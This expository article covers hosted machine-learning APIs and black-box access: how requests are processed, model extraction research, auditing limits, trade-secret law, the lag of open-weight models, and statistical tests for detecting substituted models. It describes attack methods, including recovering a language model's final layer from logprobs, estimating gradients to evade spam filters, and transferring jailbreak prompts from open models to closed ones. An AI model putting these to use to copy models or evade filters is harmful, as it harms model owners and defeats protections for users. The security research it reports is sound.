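# Machine learning as a service and the black-box access model

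## Hosted models, prediction interfaces and the meaning of black-box access

Machine learning as a service (MLaaS) is the rental of machine-learning models over the internet. The provider runs the model on its own computers, and the customer's program sends an input and gets back a prediction, a score or text. The service's application programming interface (API) defines which requests the program may send and what form the replies take. The customer does not usually receive the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or its architecture (its type and the number and width of its layers). Security researchers call this black-box access. Companies rely on it to keep their models secret, but since 2016 researchers have measured how much an outsider can still copy or infer.

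Machine learning as a service (MLaaS) is older than the language models that now dominate it. Google introduced its Prediction API in 2011, and Amazon followed some years later. A month after Amazon's launch, Dorard compared four services in *Machine Learning Wars* and found that each had the same two methods. One took a dataset and returned the identifier of a model trained on it, and the other took that identifier and a new input and returned a prediction. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, still divide MLaaS into training APIs and prediction APIs, although customers of a language-model service need not use a training API because the model is already trained.

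### The path of one request

The documentation of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes an example of nearly the smallest request one can send to a language model. The header contains a secret API key and the version of the interface. The body specifies a model, limits the reply to 1,024 tokens (the words or parts of words that a language model processes as units), and contains a single message, "Hello, world".

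The key serves as a login. The service uses it to identify the account, which determines what the account may use and who will pay. The service then checks whether it can accept the request. The reasons for refusal listed in Anthropic's *HTTP errors* include a key without permission for the resource, a request larger than 32 megabytes, an account that has hit its rate limit, and too much traffic for the service to answer anyone.

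The service must then convert a request that passes into a form the model can process. In 2016 this meant turning a table row into numbers. For a language model, the service may first prepend the developer's standing instructions or earlier turns of a stored conversation, and it then splits the text into tokens. If the result is too long for the model, the interface described in OpenAI's *Create a model response* rejects the request by default but can instead drop items from the beginning of the conversation.

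The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the computation as

f(p) = softmax(W · g(p)).

Here p is the sequence of input tokens. The function g, which is almost the whole network, turns p into a list of h numbers called the hidden state. The last layer, the matrix W, turns the hidden state into one raw score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. In LLaMA, a family of models with published parameters, h ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 and l is 32,000.

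Softmax turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logarithms of these probabilities, called logprobs, are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each logprob is the logit minus the same constant, about 2.41, so the differences between logits stay the same. An outsider who can read logprobs can therefore learn much more about the model's last layer than one who sees only the words. A classifier with a softmax layer works the same way, with one logit for each label instead of each token, and a prediction service reports the resulting probability as its confidence score.

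To write a reply, the service draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply ends. It puts the text in a structured record with an identifier, the model's name, the reason the model stopped and a count of tokens, on which the bill is based. A sample reply in OpenAI's documentation records 8,438 input tokens and 398 output tokens. It lists separately the input cached from earlier requests and the reasoning tokens, which are the intermediate text a model writes while working towards its answer. The services of 2016 charged by the prediction. Amazon charged 10 cents per thousand predictions, and Google charged at least 50 cents per thousand.

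### Owners, hosts, customers and resellers

Up to five parties are involved in such a request. The model owner holds the rights to the model and decides what outsiders may see of it. The hosting platform runs the model. The customer has the account and pays for access. The end user uses the customer's product, often without an account at the service. A reseller buys access and sells it to its own customers. One company often fills several of these roles, and the way companies divide them has changed considerably in ten years.

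Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, set out the terms of five early services:

| Service | Trained model can be downloaded | Customer can charge others for predictions | Replies include confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | no | no | yes |
| Microsoft | no | no | yes |
| BigML | yes | yes | yes |
| PredictionIO | yes | no | no |
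| Google | no | yes | yes |

These services trained models on data that customers supplied. At BigML and Google, a customer could then sell the model's predictions to other users, who could only query it. At Amazon, Microsoft and Google, even the customer who had supplied the data could only query the model, not download it. Google also did not disclose which training algorithm it had used. Four of the five services returned precise probabilities along with the label, as a convenience to honest customers.

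A customer of a language-model API in late 2026 usually brings no training data. The owner has already trained the model, and every customer is an outsider. Hosting has become complicated. An exclusive arrangement tied OpenAI to Microsoft's cloud until the two companies revised it in 2026. A month later, GPT-5.5 went on general sale through Bedrock, the model service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS (InfoQ, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra followed on 8 September (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Amazon charges the same prices as OpenAI for the GPT-5.6 models and counts the spending towards the customer's existing AWS commitment (Amazon, 2026).

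On Bedrock, a model's owner gives its software to AWS. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies the software into accounts that only the Bedrock team operates and the owner cannot access, so the owner cannot see the logs or customers' prompts and replies. As a condition of sale, some owners require AWS staff to review what customers send. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS does this review inside its own boundary and does not share the content with the owner.

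Anthropic sells Claude through Bedrock on these terms, but it also offers the model through AWS in a second way. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes an arrangement in which AWS handles login, access control and billing, while Anthropic runs the model and processes the data. A customer can therefore reach the same model by two routes, but Anthropic can monitor the queries on only one of them. Resellers add another layer between the model's owner and its users. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* quotes one customer, OpenRouter, that offers its own users access to Claude. An owner can see a reseller's account but not necessarily the people using the model through it. OpenAI asks its customers to include a stable identifier for each end user, preferably a scrambled version of the name or e-mail address, so that it can trace breaches of its usage policies to individual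 users.

### Degrees of access

Tramèr and colleagues call a model white-box if users may download a version to use locally, and black-box if they can reach it only through the prediction interface. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, instead classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the architecture. A black-box attacker can send queries but knows almost nothing else about the system, and a gray-box attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters. Someone who rents a model whose architecture is public therefore has black-box access under the first scheme and gray-box knowledge under the second. The access-based definition is more useful for studying interfaces, because an owner can control what the interface returns but not what people already know.

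Black-box services differ in how much information they return with each prediction. The most restrictive return only a label, one of c possible classes. Others return confidence scores, which are c numbers between 0 and 1. In 2016 Amazon gave these scores to 16 significant digits and BigML to five decimal places. A language model that returns only text is close to the label-only case, because each token is in effect a label picked from a very large set. The interface can also return top logprobs, the log probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI currently limits these to 20 tokens per position, out of a vocabulary that in GPT-4 held about 100,000.

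Some interfaces give customers access closer to the model's internals. Some return embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model. Others offer fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the provider adjusts a copy of the model's parameters to fit them. The customer can then query the adjusted model but does not receive a copy of it.

Writers disagree about where black-box access ends on this scale. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which is about outside safety testers, classes logprobs and embeddings as grey-box access and the ability to fine-tune as white-box. Carlini and colleagues, however, apply "black-box" to interfaces that return logprobs. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical holder of grey-box access is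 a business that deploys another company's model and has its own logs and instructions, but no weights. A reader can learn rather little from the colour alone and has to check which outputs the interface returns.

### Direct queries and hidden preprocessing

It also matters whether the outsider's input reaches the model unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, where the outsider chooses x and receives f(x), from indirect ones, where the outsider sends a raw input M and receives f(ex(M)). The feature-extraction function ex converts raw inputs into the numbers the model operates on, and the outsider may not know this function.

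Amazon's 2016 service, for example, by default replaced each numeric field with a set of yes-or-no entries that recorded which of several bins the value fell into. It set the edges of the bins so that each held an equal share of the training data. A customer who sent an age of 41 did not know where the edges lay, or whether 42 would produce a different model input. Such conversions are generally many-to-one, so different raw inputs can become identical. There can also be points in the model's input space that no raw input reaches. Both properties make an outsider's work harder, though Tramèr and colleagues worked out Amazon's conversion by sending further queries. Similarly, the end user of a product built on a language model cannot see the instructions that surround their text when it reaches the model.

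### The oracle assumption

In formal terms, the owner assumes that the service acts as an oracle. It computes y = f(x) for each query x, and an outsider who has sent n queries knows only the pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and whatever follows from them. Carlini and colleagues explicitly adopt this assumption for their own attack, and rule out response times and other implementation details as sources of information.

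The black-box assumption does not limit how much an outsider can infer from the query-answer pairs. Two candidate models that would have answered all n queries alike are indistinguishable to the outsider, but each new answer rules out the candidates that disagree with it. For logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it into a probability, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to narrow the candidates to one. This result is compatible with a perfect oracle, which reveals nothing except its answers.

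Real services are not perfect oracles either, partly because y is seldom a fixed function of x. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of tokens is, and at OpenAI it ranges from 0 to 2. At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce different replies, so f(x) must represent a probability distribution from which each reply is drawn.

Replies also contain more than the answer. When BigML returned a prediction from a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs by a chain of questions, it also listed the fields those questions had used, which revealed part of the tree's structure. OpenAI's replies include the number of reasoning tokens used, how much of the input came from the cache and which class of service handled the request, and a refusal comes with a code for its reason. Some request settings change what the model computes or reveals: the number of logprobs, the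 reasoning effort and, in the interfaces that Carlini and colleagues studied, a logit bias that raised or lowered the scores of chosen tokens. In 2016 most services let customers leave fields blank, which an attacker could use in a similar way.

The formula holds if x includes every setting and y includes every field. But f then represents the whole service rather than the model alone, so an owner who considers only what the model's answers reveal has not considered everything that f reveals.

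Timing fits the formula less neatly because it is not part of the reply. Someone watching the connection can see the size and arrival time of each piece of a streamed answer, even if encryption hides the words. OpenAI's *Get a model response* documents an option that adds random characters to the pieces. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Wei and colleagues that an attacker whose program shares a server with the model can recover the sizes of all its hidden layers.

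A service may also keep state, meaning whatever it carries over from one request to the next. OpenAI stores responses for at least 30 days unless the customer opts out, and a new request can build on an old one. The interface in Anthropic's *Messages* does not carry over the conversation, so the customer's program has to send all of it again with each request. But it too has a prompt cache, which a request can fill without producing any text, so one request can still affect how the service handles the next. The handling of a request can also depend on the account. For example, OpenAI's replies record which of three access programmes for cybersecurity work applied to the request.

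A more complete formula would be (y, t) = F(x, s, a, h), where x is the request, s the settings, a the account, h the history of earlier requests, y the reply, and t everything else an observer can measure.

### Model extraction and how to measure it

Model extraction is the use of query access to copy a model's behaviour or recover its parameters. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) describes the common form, in which the attacker writes queries, records the responses until a query budget runs out, and trains a surrogate model to match those responses as closely as possible.

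How good the copy is depends on what the attacker wants it for. Carlini and colleagues, following Jagielski and colleagues (2020), separate two goals, accuracy and fidelity. An attacker who wants accuracy needs a surrogate that does the task as well as the original, while one who wants fidelity needs a surrogate that gives the same outputs as the original on every input, including its mistakes. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right. If a surrogate gets 95 right but its five errors fall on images that the original labelled correctly, the two disagree on 15 images. A second surrogate that gets 90 right and makes the same ten mistakes as the original is a perfect copy. The first surrogate is better for someone who wants a free substitute, and the second is better for someone, such as a spammer, who is looking for inputs that will get past the original.

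Tramèr and colleagues measure fidelity with two error rates. Let d(f(x), f̂(x)) be 0 if the target model f and the surrogate f̂ give the same label for input x, and 1 if they differ. The test error R_test is the average of d over a test set, whose inputs resemble the training data. The uniform error R_unif is the average of d over points drawn uniformly from the whole input space, and 10,000 points were enough for a stable estimate. Where the service returns probabilities, they also use a finer distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, which captures differences in confidence even when the labels match.

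Either error rate can be higher than the other. One copied neural network matched its original on 98% of test inputs but only 94% of uniform ones. A copy of a decision tree for spam agreed with the original on 100% of uniform inputs, to two decimal places, but on only 87% of the test set, presumably because real e-mails occupy a small region of the input space that random points seldom fall in. Uniform error is of little use for language models, since a random string of tokens is almost always gibberish, and any fidelity figure depends heavily on whose prompts are used in the test.

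## Why owners withhold parameters and architecture, and what this costs others

Owners can earn money from a model without hiding it. Two of the five services of 2016 let customers download the models they had trained, and several developers now charge for access to models whose parameters anyone can download. Owners who withhold parameters do so because anyone who has them can run the model or sell access to it. The architecture alone is not enough to run the model, but knowing it saves a competitor some of the work of finding a good design.

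### Income from queries

The owner pays for training before the first sale and earns the money back query by query. If training costs T, each query sells for p, and answering it costs c, the owner breaks even after T/(p − c) queries. With T at $1 million and a margin of 0.05 cents per query, the owner must sell 2 billion queries. A customer who can build a good copy with q queries, and who spends S on training it, pays qp + S in total. Leaving aside the cost of running the copy, this saves money for anyone who expects to need more than q + S/p predictions.

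The simple models of 2016 could be copied with few queries. Tramèr and colleagues attacked models they had set up themselves at Amazon and BigML. Copying a logistic regression at Amazon took 1,485 queries and two and a half minutes, which comes to about 15 cents at Amazon's price. Copying a decision tree at BigML took 4,013 queries. BigML charged between 10 cents and $5 per thousand, depending on the subscription, so the copy would have cost between 40 cents and $20. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input the researchers tried.

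After *Wired* magazine reported the study, BigML replied on its blog in atakancetinsoy's *Hype or Reality?*. The company argued that selling predictions is a poor long-term business unless the seller keeps improving the model. BigML itself charged for computing capacity, and none of its customers was selling predictions at the time. BigML added that an owner who wanted to sell predictions could charge enough for each one to make copying too expensive. This remedy is weak because honest customers would have to pay the higher price too. For 4,013 queries to cost $10,000, each would have to cost about $2.50. The argument about improvement is more convincing, since a copy doesn't include any improvements the owner makes later.

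### Secrecy towards competitors

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as OpenAI's reasons for withholding the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. Carlini and colleagues explain these reasons by noting that such models are expensive to train and that a model is easier to attack when more is known about it. They also quote a sentence from Google's report on PaLM 2 that says size and architecture "are withheld from external publication", without giving a reason.

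Competition is a plausible reason for withholding these details, since a developer that knows the size of a rival's model and how much computation went into it can skip some expensive experiments. But the details don't stay secret for long, and some can be recovered through the API. Carlini and colleagues recovered the width and final layer of two OpenAI models for under $20.

OpenAI gave up some of this secrecy in November 2026, when it published the log-perplexity of its base models. This is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text that the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower figure means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that the numbers give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI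 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from the figures that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from reasoning. This would have been very useful to a competitor deciding in 2024 where to spend its computing budget, but it is less useful now. The measure also covers only pretraining, and it is hard to compare across models that split text into tokens differently.

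### Private data and evadable filters

Keeping a model secret can also protect the people whose records were used to train it. A kernel logistic regression model contains some of its training examples, because it classifies new inputs by comparing them with those examples. If a hospital trained such a model on patient records, publishing the model could mean publishing some of those records. Most other models hold only learned numbers, but an attacker can still use these to infer facts about individual training examples. Tramèr and colleagues note that many such attacks work better when the attacker has the parameters. An outsider with only query access can try to copy the model first and then run the attack on the copy.

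Secrecy about training data also hides matters that have little to do with privacy. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor may need the training data to judge whether a developer used copyrighted works lawfully. They also cite researchers who found hateful material and images of child abuse in widely used datasets, which was possible only because the researchers had access to the data.

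With a spam or fraud filter, the people most eager to learn the model are the ones it is supposed to catch. Someone who has the parameters can compute the gradient of the spam score, meaning how much the score changes for a small change in each input, and then alter the message in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Someone with only query access can estimate the same gradient by changing one input at a time:

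∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + εeᵢ) − f(x))/ε,

where eᵢ stands for a change in input i alone and ε is a small number. For a filter with 1,000 inputs this takes 1,001 queries for every step, and it works only if the service returns a score. Hiding the parameters therefore makes evasion slower and easier to notice.

Withholding a model's parameters and architecture does not prevent evasion, because the attacker can work on a different model. Casper and colleagues describe attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 in which researchers used the gradients of an openly available model to build a harmful prompt, then sent that prompt to the closed model. These were among the most effective attacks of the time. The GPT-4 report's safety argument for withholding details is therefore only partly sound, because withholding them makes attacks harder, but less so when similar models are public.

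### Control after release

An owner that runs the model on its own servers can correct a fault for every customer at once, look for misuse, close an account, or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the parameters, it can do none of this with the copies people have already downloaded. Safety training offers little protection then, because anyone who has the parameters can fine-tune the model, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid that training.

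An owner who hosts a model can correct, restrict or withdraw it, which would be hard to do otherwise. This control is a better reason for hosting than the others, but it justifies withholding only the parameters. The owner could publish the architecture, the model's size and the training method and still have the same control.

### Trade secrets and terms of use

Trade-secret law supports this secrecy and to some extent encourages it. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Parameters, architecture and training methods can all meet this test. Protection requires no registration and lasts as long as the information stays secret. Publication ends it permanently, so an owner undecided about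 openness has a legal reason to wait.

Trade-secret protection is narrower than patent protection. It prohibits obtaining a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of confidence, but gives nobody a monopoly on the information. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that trade-secret law does not stop people from discovering a secret by fair and honest means, which include independent invention and reverse engineering. Reverse engineering means taking the finished product and working out how its maker produced it. The 2016 Act excludes it from its list of improper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, lets people observe, study and test a product that is available to the public.

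It is less clear whether a customer who sends a hosted model thousands of queries is reverse engineering it in this sense. A US appeals court considered a similar question in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), where the defendants had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The court held that taking so many quotes by machine might be improper even though anyone could look up a single one. A model owner could make the same argument about someone who collects a model's answers in bulk.

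Owners write the prohibition into their terms of use rather than wait for courts to decide the question. OpenAI's business terms forbid customers to use output to develop AI models that compete with its products, and separately forbid model extraction. OpenAI has allowed some exceptions, such as a classifier that a customer trains for itself and does not distribute. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, customers may not use the service to build a competing product or train a competing model, and may not reverse engineer or duplicate the service.

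An owner can close the account of a customer who breaks these terms, and can sue for breach of contract. But a contract binds only those who accepted it, which excludes somebody who merely finds a model's replies on a public website and trains on them. Copyright offers doubtful protection, particularly where the owner's terms assign the rights in the output to the customer, as OpenAI's do. In 2016 BigML compared extraction to breaking copy protection, said it knew of no major lawsuit over a copied model, and expected the law to mature. Ten years later owners still rely heavily on contracts, and have added technical defences against distillation.

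### The case for openness

Cryptographers have distrusted secret designs since the nineteenth century. Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, holds that a cipher should remain secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. A secret design is less safe than it seems, because it may leak or an enemy may work it out, and fewer people look for its faults while it is secret.

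Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay secure even if everything except its key is public, applies only partly to machine learning. The architecture can be treated as the design and the parameters as the key, but parameters make a poor key. Someone who loses a cryptographic key can generate another in moments, whereas replacing a large model's parameters requires training it again. A good cipher also reveals nothing practically useful about its key, however many messages an enemy reads, whereas a model computes every answer from its parameters, so every answer reveals some information about them. The principle is a good argument against a spam filter that works only while spammers don't know its design, but it doesn't show owners how to publish parameters and keep the income from them.

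BigML made the more basic objection that any model outsiders can query is a service for labelling data, and that enough labels will train an approximate copy. Machine learning already copies human experts by training on their judgements, so the company found it "utterly unremarkable" that the same method works on a machine. It gave the example of an airline, whose pricing strategy anyone can reproduce by looking up enough fares, without knowing whether a model, a program or a committee sets them. BigML did admit that single decision trees are easy to copy, while random forests, which combine many trees, are harder. It believed it could detect and slow down the systematic queries needed to make a good copy of a complex model.

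Models whose developers publish their parameters, usually called weights, provide a test of how much secrecy is worth. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag behind proprietary models using the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

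The lag depends a good deal on when it is measured. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Other flagship releases lagged by 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 95 days (Kimi K3) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) at launch. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

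Estimates by other methods are mostly somewhat higher. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that the leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* (July 2026). For most of 2025, the institute had put the gap at six to ten months. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated the gap at 4.4 months in September by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Two months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that chip controls and defences against distillation could increase the Chinese developers' lag to nine months.

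Withholding a model therefore gives its owner a lead of months rather than years, but these figures don't directly measure the value of secrecy. Open developers may be close behind partly because they train on the outputs of closed models. If so, owners who hide their parameters to protect their lead are also reducing it by letting others query their models.

A lead of months can still be worth a great deal of money. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most traffic on the reseller OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight. Closed providers took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025, a figure that Tom's Hardware attributes to the Linux Foundation. The two figures cover different periods and are not directly comparable, but heavy use of open models does not mean that their owners earn much from them.

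Openness also has limits in practice. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips such models need. Most people who download it will end up renting it from a host anyway. And none of the 16 notable open releases in Mozilla's report came with the recipe for its training data. Even developers that give away the parameters, it seems, keep their methods and data to themselves. (Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.)

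### What an auditor cannot see

Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit, by which they mean a structured outside evaluation of a system's risks. An auditor can try only a minute fraction of the possible inputs, and the choice of inputs shapes the result. A developer that knows the test questions can correct its system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also cannot separate the model from the filters around it, so a refusal may come from either.

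If an auditor sends n randomly chosen requests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 requests without a failure, that upper limit is 0.1%, or 10,000 failures a day for a service that handles 10 million requests a day. The calculation also assumes that users send ordinary requests, but the auditor may worry most about someone who deliberately searches for requests that cause failures.

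With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, rather than relying on luck to find them. The auditor can also change the model's internal values directly, which triggers some failures more easily than any text input would. Fine-tuning can show whether a dangerous ability that safety training seemed to remove is still present. Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation, code and the developer's own test results, which help an auditor decide where to look.

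Casper and colleagues' example of looking inside a model concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might want to know whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With query access, the auditor can only compare examples. With access to the model's internal values, the auditor can train a classifier to detect which political view the user has expressed. If no classifier can do this, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to that view. This is better evidence than a set of examples, but it is not proof, because the information may be stored in a form the classifier could not detect. Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect.

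Owners reply that fuller access could leak the model, which would expose their trade secrets and might put a dangerous system in the wrong hands. Casper and colleagues take this risk seriously and propose several safeguards. Auditors could run any analysis through an interface that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers, or develop tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. Where that is too restrictive, auditors could work at the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, like those in financial auditing, would bind them afterwards. The developers' own staff may be a greater danger to secrets than auditors are, because AI companies regularly hire from one another.

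The special interface is the least developed part of this solution. Casper and colleagues concede that some apparently harmless outputs, such as products of weights and activations, might allow an auditor to reconstruct the parameters, and that nobody has yet designed an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure. Working on-site avoids much of this difficulty, but it requires travel and the developer's goodwill.

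*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists the advantages of such access: it shows how the system really behaves, works for any type of model, and carries fewer risks than stronger access. Auditors can still ask for more than the minimum, so the two papers are closer than their titles suggest. The danger is that the minimum becomes the norm. As of early 2024, every outside audit of a leading model that Casper and colleagues knew of had been black-box, apart from some limited documentation. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

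### What regulators and government evaluators can demand

The EU's AI Act gives officials powers that private auditors lack. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including the architecture and the number of parameters, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. OpenAI left both details out of the GPT-4 report. Developers of open models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

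Article 92 goes further and allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself. It may do so to judge whether a provider complies with the Act, if the documents it has obtained are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these fines. Article 92 does not mention parameters by name, so what "technical means" covers may depend on the first disputed request.

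In Britain and the United States, evaluators have relied largely on agreements with developers. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had given the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, versions of its systems with different levels of protection, including none, as well as scores from its safety classifiers. This access, which ordinary customers don't get, lets an evaluator test the model separately from its filters. That removes one of Casper and colleagues' objections, but the developer still decides what to share.

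### Testing whether an API serves the promised model

Customers cannot see whether the model that answers is the one they are paying for. A host can save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantised one, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. It may also change the model by accident, for example through a bug in the code that samples tokens. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test for such changes that a customer can run using only text replies.

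The customer needs a reference, such as the published weights of an open model run on a trusted machine. The customer sends the same set of prompts to the reference and to the API, collects several replies to each, and asks whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution. To compare two replies, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which they have the same token. They then compute

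D = (average similarity within the reference replies) + (average similarity within the API replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

This is a form of the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Suppose the reference replies are "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the API's are "the dog sat" and "the dog ran". Two replies from the same set match in two word positions, and two from different sets match in 1.5 on average, so D = 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. If both sets came from the same model, D would be close to zero on average.

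To test whether D is too large to be chance, the customer can pool all the replies, split them at random into two new sets, recompute D, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are as large as the real one, the customer concludes that the distributions differ. The 5% threshold is also the false alarm rate the customer accepts.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. They used 25 prompts, each the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten replies per prompt and up to 50 tokens per reply. The test's median power, the share of real changes it detected, was 77.4% across several kinds of quantisation and a watermark. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit parameters from 32-bit ones, a change many customers would accept anyway. The easiest change to detect was a swap to a different model. Even when the researchers compared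 characters instead of tokens, which makes the test less sensitive, they detected every swap except some within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75%.

They then audited 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, and the researchers lowered the false-alarm threshold to 1%. Eleven of the 31 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity failed every test, and its Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was. Together.ai, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

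A failed test shows that the replies differ from the reference. It does not establish fraud, because the cause may be quantisation, a watermark, a software error or an undisclosed setting. It also does not establish that the replies are worse. On programming tasks, the measured distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two endpoints.

Gao and colleagues assumed that the host was not trying to hide anything. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied hosts that try to hide a substitution. The simplest way is to send only some requests to the cheaper model. When a host did this with 20% of requests, using an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the test did no better than chance. The mathematics of the test explains much of this result. If a share s of replies comes from the substitute, the difference between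 the average features of the two sets shrinks to s times its full size. D estimates the square of that difference, which at s = 0.2 is 4% of its full value.

Even without this trick, Cai and colleagues found that the test had power below 20% on smaller quantised models, a much less encouraging result than Gao and colleagues reported. Differences in the software that runs a model can also cause false alarms. Cai and colleagues asked several hosts for the single most likely token at every step, which should in theory remove all randomness, but the replies to 100 prompts never exactly matched those of the same model on the researchers' own machines.

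Simpler checks did worse. Classifiers trained to recognise a model by its style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but they scored around 50% on quantised copies, no better than guessing. Asking the model what it is reveals at best the family and developer, and a hidden instruction can make it claim to be something else. Quantisation also barely changes benchmark scores. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on the MMLU knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A dishonest host can also recognise well-known test questions and pass only those to the genuine model.

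Logprobs provide stronger evidence of what a host is serving, because even small changes to the parameters shift them. But they vary somewhat with hardware and software. The customer also needs a reference copy of the model and a host that returns logprobs. In March 2025, Amazon's Bedrock and Anthropic returned none, and Together.ai returned the logprob for a single token. The interests of owners and customers conflict here. Several providers restricted such outputs after researchers had used them to extract information about models, which removed customers' best software check on what a host is serving.

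Customers of a closed model have no weights to use as a reference, but they can compare a reseller's version with the official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test to make this comparison for three unofficial resellers, on sets of mathematics, science and safety questions. At one reseller, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave replies that differed statistically from OpenAI's. According to the paper, a pass certifies nothing beyond the questions asked. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a newer test, for 16 models from ten families, that is also designed to identify the substitute model and estimate what share of requests it handles.

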